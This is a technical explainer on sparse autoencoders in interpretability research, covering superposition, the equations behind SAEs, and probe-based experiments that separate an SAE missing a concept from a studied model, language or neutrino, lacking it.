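# Does the Sparse Autoencoder Miss a Concept, or Does the Model Lack It? Experiments That Separate the Two

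## What a sparse autoencoder does and how a concept can go missing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, the studied model, to split that activity into parts that people can name. The studied model may process text, images or physics data. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, the activation $x$, for every token or image patch. Single entries of this vector are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each dictionary vector has its own latent, a unit whose value sets how much of that vector goes into the sum. Researchers work out what a latent stands for mainly by looking at the inputs that activate it.

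Researchers sometimes look for a concept, meaning a property of the input that people can name, and find no latent for it. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), for example, a linear probe (a linear classifier trained with labels) predicted the model's angular reconstruction error from its 256-dimensional activations with an AUROC of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single SAE latent passed the validation tests for the same property. Someone who had only the SAE might have concluded that the activations didn't contain this information.

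### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores concepts along more than $d$ directions, so some of them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to project a long vector into a shorter one and then recover it. A linear network can at best store the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, but networks with a slight nonlinearity stored more features than they had dimensions.

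Superposition causes interference, so reading off one concept also picks up a share of every overlapping concept that is active at the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition therefore needs sparse concepts, each absent from most inputs, because otherwise the interference cancels the gain. Some overlap is unavoidable. For $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs add up to at least $m(m-d)/d$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this classical bound in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

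Superposition alone does not tell anyone how to read an activation. For that, SAE research leans on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes as a central conjecture of the field. It holds that many human-interpretable concepts correspond to directions, and that an activation is roughly their weighted sum:

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $f_j(x)$ is its strength, which is zero on most inputs. If the hypothesis holds, finding the directions and strengths from activations alone is a sparse dictionary learning problem. But the hypothesis may not hold everywhere. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites circular representations in language models and, in small recurrent networks, "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. It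 also mentions a weaker hypothesis, in which only some features are linear.

### The equations

An SAE with $n$ latents (its width) computes a code $z$ from the activation and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the code:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

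$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + S(z),$$

where $S$ is a penalty on codes that use many latents. The common designs differ in $\sigma$ and $S$:

- ReLU: $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $S = \lambda\|z\|_1$ charges for the sum of the code's values.
- TopK: $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so $S = 0$.
- JumpReLU: $\sigma$ keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and $S = \lambda\|z\|_0$ charges for the number of active latents.

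Researchers report two measurements for nearly every SAE. L0, written $k$, is the average number of latents active on one activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than always predicting the mean.

The word "encoder" has several meanings in this literature. The SAE encoder is the map from $x$ to $z$, but papers in vision and biology often call the studied model "the encoder", so "the encoder lacks a concept" can mean either that the SAE misses it or that the model lacks it. In work on the theory of superposition, Shi and colleagues use "encoder" for the map from concept strengths to activations. The SAE encoder is a decoder in their vocabulary, because it is meant to recover the strengths from the activations.

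### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose an activation space with $d = 2$ has three concept directions 120° apart, $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Each pair has an inner product of $-0.5$, which is 0.25 when squared. The squares sum to 1.5 over the six ordered pairs, the minimum that the bound allows. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement as a worked example, and small networks learn it.

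Now suppose an SAE has the perfect dictionary, with three latents whose dictionary vectors are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Its encoder takes the inner product of $x$ with each vector and applies ReLU, with all biases at zero.

| Concepts present | Activation $x$ | Code $z$ | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Concept 1 at strength 2, concept 2 at strength 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
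| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

When one concept is present, the inner products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values, which are only interference, to zero, so the concept is recovered exactly.

With two concepts present, the latent for concept 2 does not activate. Its inner product with $x$ is $-0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.87 \times 0.87$, or zero, because the interference from concept 1 exactly cancels the signal. The code (2, 1, 0) on the same dictionary would reconstruct $x$ perfectly, so if the SAE may use two latents, the error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. If it may use only one latent per activation, (1.5, 0, 0) is the best code that this dictionary permits, and the same error of 0.75 comes from the sparsity limit.

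When all three concepts are equally strong, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is identical to that of an empty input. No SAE, probe or later layer could distinguish the two inputs, even though the squared error is zero.

An SAE can also miss a concept because it has too few latents. Suppose the three concepts occur one at a time, equally often and at equal strength, and the SAE has two latents, no biases and a budget of one active latent. Reconstruction error is lowest when two concepts get a latent each and the third is dropped, which leaves an FVU of one third. A linear probe along the dropped direction would still detect that concept without error.

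### How a concept comes to lack a latent

Whether a concept has a latent depends on how strictly a match is defined. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of data points and define matches of different strictness. Detection requires only that some latent, or some group of latents active together, covers the whole set. Separation also requires that the match exclude other concepts on the observed data. A concept can therefore lack a latent of its own while a group of latents covers it. Under any of these standards, a missing latent has one of three kinds of explanation.

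**(a) The activations do not contain the concept.** This can be true at one layer and token position but false at another. In Gemma-2-2B, information about a word's first letter has moved to the final token of the prompt by layer 18, so an SAE applied to the word's own token from that layer on will not find it. In chess, the model may represent some concepts only weakly. Karvonen and colleagues tested a transformer trained on move transcripts, and Shi and colleagues report that linear probes fell short of an $F_1$ score of 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategy concepts. The SAEs did worst on those same concepts.

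However, a low linear probe score is weaker evidence that the model lacks a concept than it seems. For example, two concepts can share a single dimension with opposite signs, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$, where each is independently 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The best linear prediction of either concept explains only half of its variance, however small $p$ is, because both concepts contribute equally to the variance of $x$. A ReLU applied to $x$ predicts $f_1$ incorrectly only when both concepts are present, so it reaches an $R^2$ of $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. An SAE could learn the directions of both concepts.

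**(b) The activations contain the concept, but not as one sparse direction.** Days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle, which takes two coordinates to describe. Other structure may be dense, meaning present on nearly every input. An SAE would have to activate a latent for it each time, and may leave it out if the sparsity penalty outweighs the improvement in reconstruction. Better training of the same SAE design would not necessarily produce one clean latent in either case.

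**(c) The activations contain the concept as a sparse direction and the SAE misses it.** An SAE that is too narrow has to merge concepts or drop them, and the sparsity setting can have a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features together, and that too many active latents allow a different kind of degenerate mixture. The training data also matter. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on task data came close to matching a dictionary built from labels, while SAEs trained on the full pretraining distribution did worse on every test. The full-distribution SAEs were also tuned less, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

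Optimisation is a separate cause. Some latents stop activating during training and then hardly learn again. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die at large widths. By changing the initialisation and adding a loss term, they reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Even when latents stay active, training can stall at a poor solution. In the simulations of *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, but the dictionary vectors turned toward the true directions only slowly and incompletely. The remaining cause is the SAE encoder, as in the second row of the table above.

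Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 agenda for the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists the causes of missing latents as an open question. Shi and colleagues returned to that agenda in 2026 and concluded that the standard sparsity objective can itself favour mixtures and split concepts over the true directions. This makes (c) a plausible cause in most investigations, but doesn't establish it as the cause in any particular one.

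### The error as a sum of three gaps

Some of these causes leave separate marks on the reconstruction error. Fix a width $n$ and a sparsity $k$. For any dictionary $D$ of $n$ vectors, with its offset included, let $E_k(D)$ be the mean squared error under optimal codes: the best nonnegative codes that anyone could choose for the activations, using at most $k$ latents on average. Write $\hat{D}$ for the dictionary that training produced, and $E_{\text{SAE}}$ for the error of the trained SAE with its own encoder. Then

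$$E_{\text{SAE}} = \underbrace{\min_{D} E_k(D)}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{E_k(\hat{D}) - \min_{D} E_k(D)}_{\text{dictionary gap}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{SAE}} - E_k(\hat{D})}_{\text{encoder gap}}$$

The equation always holds because its intermediate terms cancel, and none of the three parts can be negative. The floor is the error of the best dictionary of that size. The dictionary gap is the extra error from learning a worse dictionary, whether because of unsuitable data or poor optimisation. The encoder gap is the extra error from computing codes in one quick pass.

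*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies how an old SAE becomes outdated as the studied model changes, and it uses a split much like the one between the floor and the dictionary gap. Its analysis replaces the SAE with a linear autoencoder that projects activations onto $r$ dimensions. The floor is then the sum of the $d - r$ smallest eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, and the extra error from keeping the old projection corresponds to the dictionary gap. Real SAEs have no such formula, and nobody can search all dictionaries of a given size, so the best dictionary found so far gives only an upper bound on the floor.

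The encoder gap is easier to isolate, because a solver can search for better codes while the learned dictionary stays frozen. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) follows earlier work by O'Neill and colleagues in calling it the amortization gap, because the SAE encoder is a learned approximation that takes less compute than solving a new sparse-coding problem for every activation. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a greedy solver cut the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% relative to the trained encoder, on dictionaries of 4,096 vectors. But the encoder gap may not be the main problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAEs failed on new combinations of familiar concepts, and that better codes on the learned dictionary did not fix this, because the dictionary vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. With a correct dictionary, the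 problem was solvable at every scale tested.

Another argument favors keeping the SAE encoder simple. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, following Bricken and colleagues, suggest that if reading a concept takes an iterative solver, the studied model may be unable to read it either. They did not test this empirically. If they are right, a solver recovers some information that the activations contain but the studied model never uses.

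In learning theory, "approximation error" means the loss that remains for the best member of a class of models, before finite data and imperfect training add their own share. Only the floor fits that description. For SAEs the phrase is more useful in a broader sense, covering everything the SAE loses of what the activations contain, since a gap in the list of latents looks the same whether width, sparsity, data, optimisation or the SAE encoder produced it. (Zhang and colleagues use "concept approximation" for something else again: the strictest grade of match, in which latents fit a concept tightly even where there are no data.)

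The floor reflects both the SAE's limited capacity and representational structure, meaning what the activations contain and in what form. The two-latent SAE described earlier dropped one of three concepts and left a third of the variance unexplained. A second studied model might have activations that hold only two concept directions, plus unstructured variation that makes up a third of the variance and is spread thinly over hundreds of other dimensions. The best two-latent SAE for that model would also leave about a third unexplained. Only the first model has a concept without a latent. One more latent would remove the error in the first case and hardly reduce it in the second, but a single SAE of width two can't show this, even if it is perfectly trained. In practice a single SAE reveals even less, because it gives only the total error. Scaling laws fitted across many widths tend to level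 off above zero. Gao and colleagues fitted one of these laws and could not say where the constant comes from.

### Missing variance and missing concepts

All three gaps are measured in variance, which is a poor guide to whether a given concept is missing. A concept that appears on one token in ten thousand, and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length when it does, contributes only about one part in a hundred thousand of the total variance. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so the unexplained part could contain thousands of such concepts or none.

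A small component of an activation can strongly affect what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, built directions from how changes in the activation affect the model's chance of producing each word. For a typical concept vector, the best 16 of these directions captured only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that small component for the matching component of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped instead. These results show that a reconstruction could lose very little variance and still lose most of what matters for a behaviour, but the experiments did not test how much of the small component an SAE keeps. They also used a company's private models and have no known replication.

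Conversely, an SAE can devote many latents to a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues found an ordinary SAE with 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations used two latents there.

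An SAE can also have reconstruction error when no concept is missing. Suppose $x = a\,w$ and the dictionary contains $w$ exactly. A ReLU SAE that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ whenever $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. Every reconstruction is then too short, even though the right latent is active on all but the weakest examples.

A concept can also go missing without raising reconstruction error. This can happen when one concept implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word begins with S". If their directions are $w_2$ and $w_1$ respectively, every occurrence of *short* gives the activation $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with a separate latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct it. A dictionary that contains $w_1$ and the combined vector $w_1 + w_2$ needs only one, reconstructs just as well and has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training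 can produce this dictionary instead. The latent for S-words then does not activate on *short*. Chanin and colleagues, who named this effect absorption, found it in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. A latent that tracked words beginning with S fairly well ($F_1$ of 0.81) failed to activate on *short*, where a latent for the word itself carried the first-letter information instead.

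## Testing whether the studied model represents the concept at all

A missing latent is evidence against an SAE only if the model's activations contain the concept. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) notes that nobody knows in advance which high-level concepts a language model should have learned, or even whether they occur in its training data. Researchers usually check whether the concept is present by training a linear probe directly on the model's activations.

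### Building a linear probe

Researchers start by collecting inputs with and without the concept. They run the studied model on each input and save the activation $x$ at one layer and one token position. They then fit a weight vector $v$ and an offset $c$ so that the score

$$s(x) = v \cdot x + c$$

is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Logistic regression, the most common method, converts the score to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and penalises both wrong predictions and large weights. The AUROC is the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it.

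Wrong labels limit the AUROC that any probe can reach. If a quarter of the labels in a balanced dataset were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score 0.75. Standard datasets may have error rates this high. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a widely used collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of the sentences.

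The probe also needs to be scored on held-out examples, because a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ affinely independent points. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a probe trained on 1,024 examples can separate its training set perfectly even if the labels are random. Choices such as the layer or the size of the weight penalty need a separate validation set.

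A shuffled-label control shows what the whole procedure produces by chance. Researchers permute the labels, repeat every step and check that the test AUROC is about 0.5. The AUROC will be higher if they chose the best layer or latent on the test data. For example, if an SAE has 131,000 latents whose values are continuous, independent and unrelated to the concept, the best of them would reach an AUROC of about 0.68 on 100 positive and 100 negative examples.

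The probe may also detect a word rather than a concept. To check this, a token-identity baseline trains a classifier that is given only the token at the probed position and nothing from the studied model. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe may succeed only because the model retains the identity of the token it has just read. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it activated mainly on periods and other punctuation. They had taken activations from the last token, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a period more often. A logistic regression probe on the activations also responded most strongly to punctuation. Cues can also span several tokens, so *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests supposed reasoning latents by injecting tokens into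 text and by using a language model to help construct counterexamples.

Finally, the probe should work on data with different surface cues. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether Gemma 2's activations show that a question is answerable. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. On other SQuAD questions, a probe on layer 31 was about 90% accurate, and the best single latent about 80%. Results on new datasets varied widely; for example, the probe did badly on questions about celebrities, and the top latents did badly on yes/no questions. A probe that fails to transfer may have learned a quirk of its training data, or the model may represent answerability differently in different settings.

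The same experiments show how a search can miss an existing latent. At layer 20, the SAE had good latents for three of the other datasets, but the SQuAD search had not selected them. A claim that a latent is missing therefore needs a search on more than one kind of data.

### Applying the probe to four objects

Once a probe works on the activation $x$, researchers can use the same labelled inputs and splits to train the same kind of probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and the best single latent.

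It also helps to keep the probe that was successful on $x$ and apply it, unchanged, to the reconstruction and the error. Because $x = \hat{x} + e$, its score divides exactly:

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot \hat{x} + v \cdot e$$

The gap between the average scores with and without the concept divides in the same way. For example, the two-latent SAE from the previous section had to represent three concepts 120° apart, each occurring alone. Here every concept has strength 1, and the probe points along $w_3$, the direction the SAE dropped.

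| Input | Score on activation | Score on reconstruction | Score on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 or 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Concept 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two thirds of the gap is in the error, as one would expect for a dropped concept. But on the reconstruction, the probe still scores every concept-3 input above all the others, which gives an AUROC of 1. It detects concept 3 by the absence of the other two. Inputs with none of the three concepts would expose this, because their reconstruction is also zero and they would get the same score as concept-3 inputs. The negative examples should therefore include inputs that lack both the concept and its usual alternatives.

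A probe on the error can also mislead in the opposite direction, by detecting a concept that already has a good latent. The sparsity penalty in a ReLU SAE causes shrinkage, which leaves an error of $(\lambda/2)\,w$ whenever the concept is clearly present, and the probe will detect the concept from that error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) measures how well a linear map from the activation predicts the error, and treats good predictions as a sign that the SAE missed linear features, but shrinkage can also produce good predictions.

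For this reason the four results have to be read together. In the table, "high" means clearly better than the baselines on held-out data.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Best latent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | High | The concept has a latent |
| High | High | Low | Low | The SAE keeps the concept but spreads it over several latents |
| High | Low | High | Low | The SAE drops the concept |
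| High | High | High | High | The concept has a latent, but the reconstruction is incomplete, for example because of shrinkage |
| High | High | High | Low | The SAE keeps part of the concept, or the probe infers it from related concepts |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | No sign of a linearly readable concept at this layer and position |
| Low | Any | Any | High | The SAE encoder's nonlinearity recovers a concept that the linear probe can't read |

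When the best single latent scores low, researchers can use a $k$-sparse probe, a linear probe restricted to the $k$ most informative latents, to measure how many latents the concept is spread across. They increase $k$ until the probe does nearly as well as one that uses all the latents.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran several of these comparisons on harmful intent in user prompts. Their new data contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, while probes on the SAE's reconstruction did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The reconstruction has as many dimensions as the activation, so the difference can't be due to probe size. The SAE probably discarded information that the probe needed.

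### The neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* gives an example of a successful probe and a failed search for a latent. The studied model, PolarBERT, processes light pulses recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in Antarctic ice. Using simulated events, it first learned to fill in masked sensors and estimate total light, and then to reconstruct each neutrino's direction. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active at a time, on the 256-dimensional vector from which PolarBERT predicts the direction. They chose these settings without using concept labels. The SAE left only 0.6% of the variance unexplained.

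The probe that reached an AUROC of 0.925 separated the quarter of events with the largest direction errors from the quarter with the smallest. Leaving out the middle half makes this task easier. A classifier that used only five simple quantities, such as the number of pulses and the total light, reached 0.787, so the activations contain more information about the error than these quantities do. Over all events, a small neural network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the true error.

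Latents had to meet a stricter standard than that, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 on one set of events. The result also had to replicate on another set and persist in comparisons between events matched on five possible confounders. One latent passed. It responds to bright events with little noise, and its AUROC was 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. No latent passed for direction error.

Other results suggest that the SAE spread this information across latents rather than losing it. The researchers trained a small network to predict the logarithm of the direction error from the same activations. Zeroing the bright-event latent raised the network's prediction by 0.31 on average. Zeroing a family of 194 latents that are less active on noisy events raised it by 0.78. For comparison, replacing the entire activation with its average shifted the prediction by 0.85.

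The evidence is more direct for the shape of an event. A linear probe predicted how closely the pulses follow a straight line with an $R^2$ of 0.52 from the activations and 0.53 from all the latents together. The best single latent reached 0.12, and it took 128 latents to get 90% of the full result. A list of named latents would omit this property, even though the SAE's code contains it.

The choice of layer also matters. No latent in the final layer passed the tests for depth in the detector, and the best had an AUROC of 0.60, but an SAE trained on layer 2 had a depth latent with an AUROC of 0.99.

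### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. They assembled 113 yes/no classification tasks, ranging from identifying an athlete's sport to judging whether one sentence implies another. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression probe on the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average values differed most between the two classes.

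The researchers compared SAE probes with five methods applied to the activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAE probes and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data.

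With plentiful, balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement even with as few as two training examples or with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. In direct comparisons using wrong labels or shifted test data, one SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression. Overall, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

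One SAE latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all, so it represents the English words but not the concept across languages.

These results do not measure how many concepts the SAEs missed. An SAE probe can lose because the SAE dropped the concept, because the concept is spread over more latents than the probe may use, or because the selection rule picked the wrong latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that probing with the model's "true" concepts, even if we had them, might be only mildly better than ordinary probing. As an exception to the general result, the interpretability company Goodfire reports that SAE probes worked best in its tests on detecting personal information, where it trained the probes on synthetic data and tested them on real data.

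### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe shows that information about the concept is available in the activations, but the studied model may never use it. Researchers can check this by replacing the activation's component along the concept's direction with its average, or with its value from an input of the opposite class, and then running the rest of the model. If the model uses the information, this should affect the output more than the same change along unrelated directions.

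Whether a model uses a concept depends on which later computation one examines. In PolarBERT, setting the bright-event latent to zero increased the error of the predicted direction by 0.034°, while zeroing unrelated latents that were active equally often increased it by 0.024°. Replacing the entire activation with its average changed the prediction by 56°. The part of PolarBERT that predicts direction therefore makes almost no use of this latent. A separate network that predicts the size of the error does depend on it, in all four SAEs trained from different random seeds, but the researchers added that network after training PolarBERT.

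If the model represents a concept but doesn't use it, an SAE without a latent for that concept is still an incomplete inventory of the activations. The gap matters much less if the goal is to explain the model's behaviour.

Interventions can also fail because they change the activation along the wrong direction. The best vector for reading a concept often differs from the vector the model adds to represent it. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" are $w_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{happy}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A probe for "cat" that is unaffected by "happy" is $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -0.75)$, and one for "happy" that is unaffected by "cat" is $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1.25)$. Adding $w_{\text{cat}}$ to an activation raises the "cat" score by 1 and leaves the "happy" score unchanged, but adding the probe vector $b_{\text{cat}}$ lowers the "happy" score by 0.94. An experimenter who steers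 with the probe vector may therefore see confusing effects even though the model uses the concept.

When a direction controls the model's behaviour, an SAE's failure to capture it is much stronger evidence against the SAE. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes one such direction, the refusal direction in a small chat model, which an SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct from a few latents.

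### Concepts that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe can also fail when the concept is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that the linear representation hypothesis often runs together. Linear representation is the weighted sum introduced earlier, $x = \sum_j f_j w_j$. Linear accessibility means that every concept $i$ also has a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers its strength to within some error $\varepsilon$:

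$$|\,b_i \cdot x - f_i\,| < \varepsilon$$

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) draws a similar line between linear and nonlinear superposition.

The two claims differ because of interference. Substituting the sum for $x$ gives

$$b_i \cdot x = f_i\,(b_i \cdot w_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(b_i \cdot w_j)$$

If $k$ concepts are active, the unwanted terms can all have the same sign. To guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, each overlap $b_i \cdot w_j$ must be smaller than roughly $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow roughly with $k^2$. A nonlinear method can instead search for a sparse set of concepts that adds up to $x$, and it needs fewer dimensions. For $m$ concepts, the requirements grow as follows:

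| Method of reading | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | $O\big(k \log (m/k)\big)$ are enough |
| Linear | At least $\Omega_\varepsilon\big(\tfrac{k^2}{\log k} \log (m/k)\big)$; $O_\varepsilon(k^2 \log m)$ are enough |

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. It estimates that recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model's activation has 4,096 dimensions, so a nonlinear method could recover its concepts even if linear probes fail to find them.

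These numbers come from setting every unknown constant in the growth formulas to 1, so they should not be used as thresholds. The lower bound also doesn't cover this example. Garg and colleagues prove it only for errors above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 2.2 here. Concept strengths in the theorem lie between −1 and 1, so even a probe that always outputs zero would never be wrong by more than 1.

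The bound also covers every concept on every possible input. Average accuracy can behave differently, as Shi and colleagues note. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes random directions and requires success only on a typical input. The required number of dimensions then grows with $k \log m$ rather than $k^2$. With a million concepts, 100 active, no noise, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions. That is still more than 4,096, because the formula requires all million readings to be right at once.

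To investigate one missing latent, a researcher needs to read out only one concept. If directions are random and active concepts have strength 1, the concept contributes 1 to its probe's output, and interference from the others has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.16 for 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions. For a concept present on one input in 10,000, a threshold of 0.7 would catch about 97% of occurrences, with roughly four false alarms per hundred correct detections. Superposition alone would therefore not prevent a linear probe from detecting this concept. However, directions in real models aren't random, and detection is harder when the concept's direction overlaps strongly with those of concepts that are often active.

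A more practical danger is that a probe may fail on new combinations of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example where the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, so concept 1 is present exactly when concept 3 is absent. A probe for concept 1 can score well by detecting the absence of concept 3, but it will fail when the two occur together. In simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes were 83% accurate on new combinations, while a classical dictionary-learning method with an iterative solver reached 92%. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% over eight datasets and the dictionary-learning approach averaged 95.8%. Those datasets did not hold back any combinations, so the results don't show how often linear probes fail this way in real models.

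A probe can also appear to fail because of the score used to evaluate it. In the earlier example $x = f_1 - f_2$, a linear probe explains only half the variance of $f_1$, but its AUROC for concept 1 is 0.995 if each concept is present 1% of the time.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. A probe that beats every baseline on new data shows that the concept can be read in at least one way. Failure rules out only a linear readout at one layer and position, with one set of labels and a limited number of examples.

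Nonlinear probes can narrow the remaining possibilities, but they need more than an offset and an activation function added to a linear probe. Garg and colleagues show that this addition does not significantly increase the number of concepts a model can store in a form the probe can read. Probes with hidden layers can do more, but so far they have rarely been necessary. Logistic regression was most often the best of Kantamneni and colleagues' five methods, and in the neutrino study a linear probe predicted direction with an average error of 61°, compared with 59° for PolarBERT's own nonlinear output stage.

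Success with a powerful probe is also harder to interpret. Suppose a model represents whether a sentence is a question and whether it mentions a person, and the concept being tested is whether exactly one of these is true. A probe that is a small neural network can compute this from the two properties even if the model never does. Training the same kind of probe on the input tokens, or on simple measurements of the input, shows how well it can compute the concept without the model's activations.

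Behavioural tests provide further evidence. For answerability, researchers could check whether the model declines questions that a passage doesn't answer, using pairs of passages that differ only in the relevant fact. If it does so reliably while every probe fails, the information is probably at another layer or token, or in a form that the probes can't read. If the model fails this test and the probes fail too, it is more plausible that the model lacks the concept, but this remains unproven because a model can carry information that doesn't show in its behaviour, as PolarBERT does with its own direction error.

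### Removing the concept from the studied model's training data

The strongest control is to train the studied model twice, once with the concept in its training data and once without. Both copies start from the same random weights and see the same examples in the same order, except that the second copy sees neutral examples of similar length and style in place of those that contain the concept. Researchers then train the same kind of probe and SAE on each copy, using identical inputs so that a change in the latents can't come from a difference in the SAE's training data.

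The probe's score on the copy without the concept is a realistic baseline because it includes everything a probe can pick up from individual words, related concepts and accidental structure in the network. If the probe does equally well on both copies, it isn't detecting anything the model learned from the removed examples. If it does much better on the copy with the concept, and neither copy's SAE has a matching latent, the SAE has missed something the model learned.

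Removing a concept completely is difficult because a model never trained on the phrase "living room" can still learn "living" and "room" and combine them. The experiment also needs several pairs of models, because two training runs can differ by chance. Training models with the concept at its full frequency, a tenth of it, a hundredth of it and zero would show whether, as the frequency rises, the probe starts to work before a latent appears.

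The neutrino study partly provides this control by comparing PolarBERT before and after training on direction. A linear probe predicted an event's total light with an $R^2$ of 0.997 before that stage and 0.960 after it. Probes for depth and distance from the detector's centre did about equally well at both stages. PolarBERT's original training task included estimating total light, but the later task did not, so the decline suggests that information can become harder to read when training stops rewarding it. However, the researchers changed the task without removing the concept from the data, and total light remained easy to read. The comparison therefore can't show how well a probe does on a concept that the model never learned.

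An untrained copy of the network can serve as a baseline and takes less compute than training another model. It shows how well a probe can read the concept from an input that has passed only through random weights. It does not control for related concepts that a model would learn from the rest of its training data.

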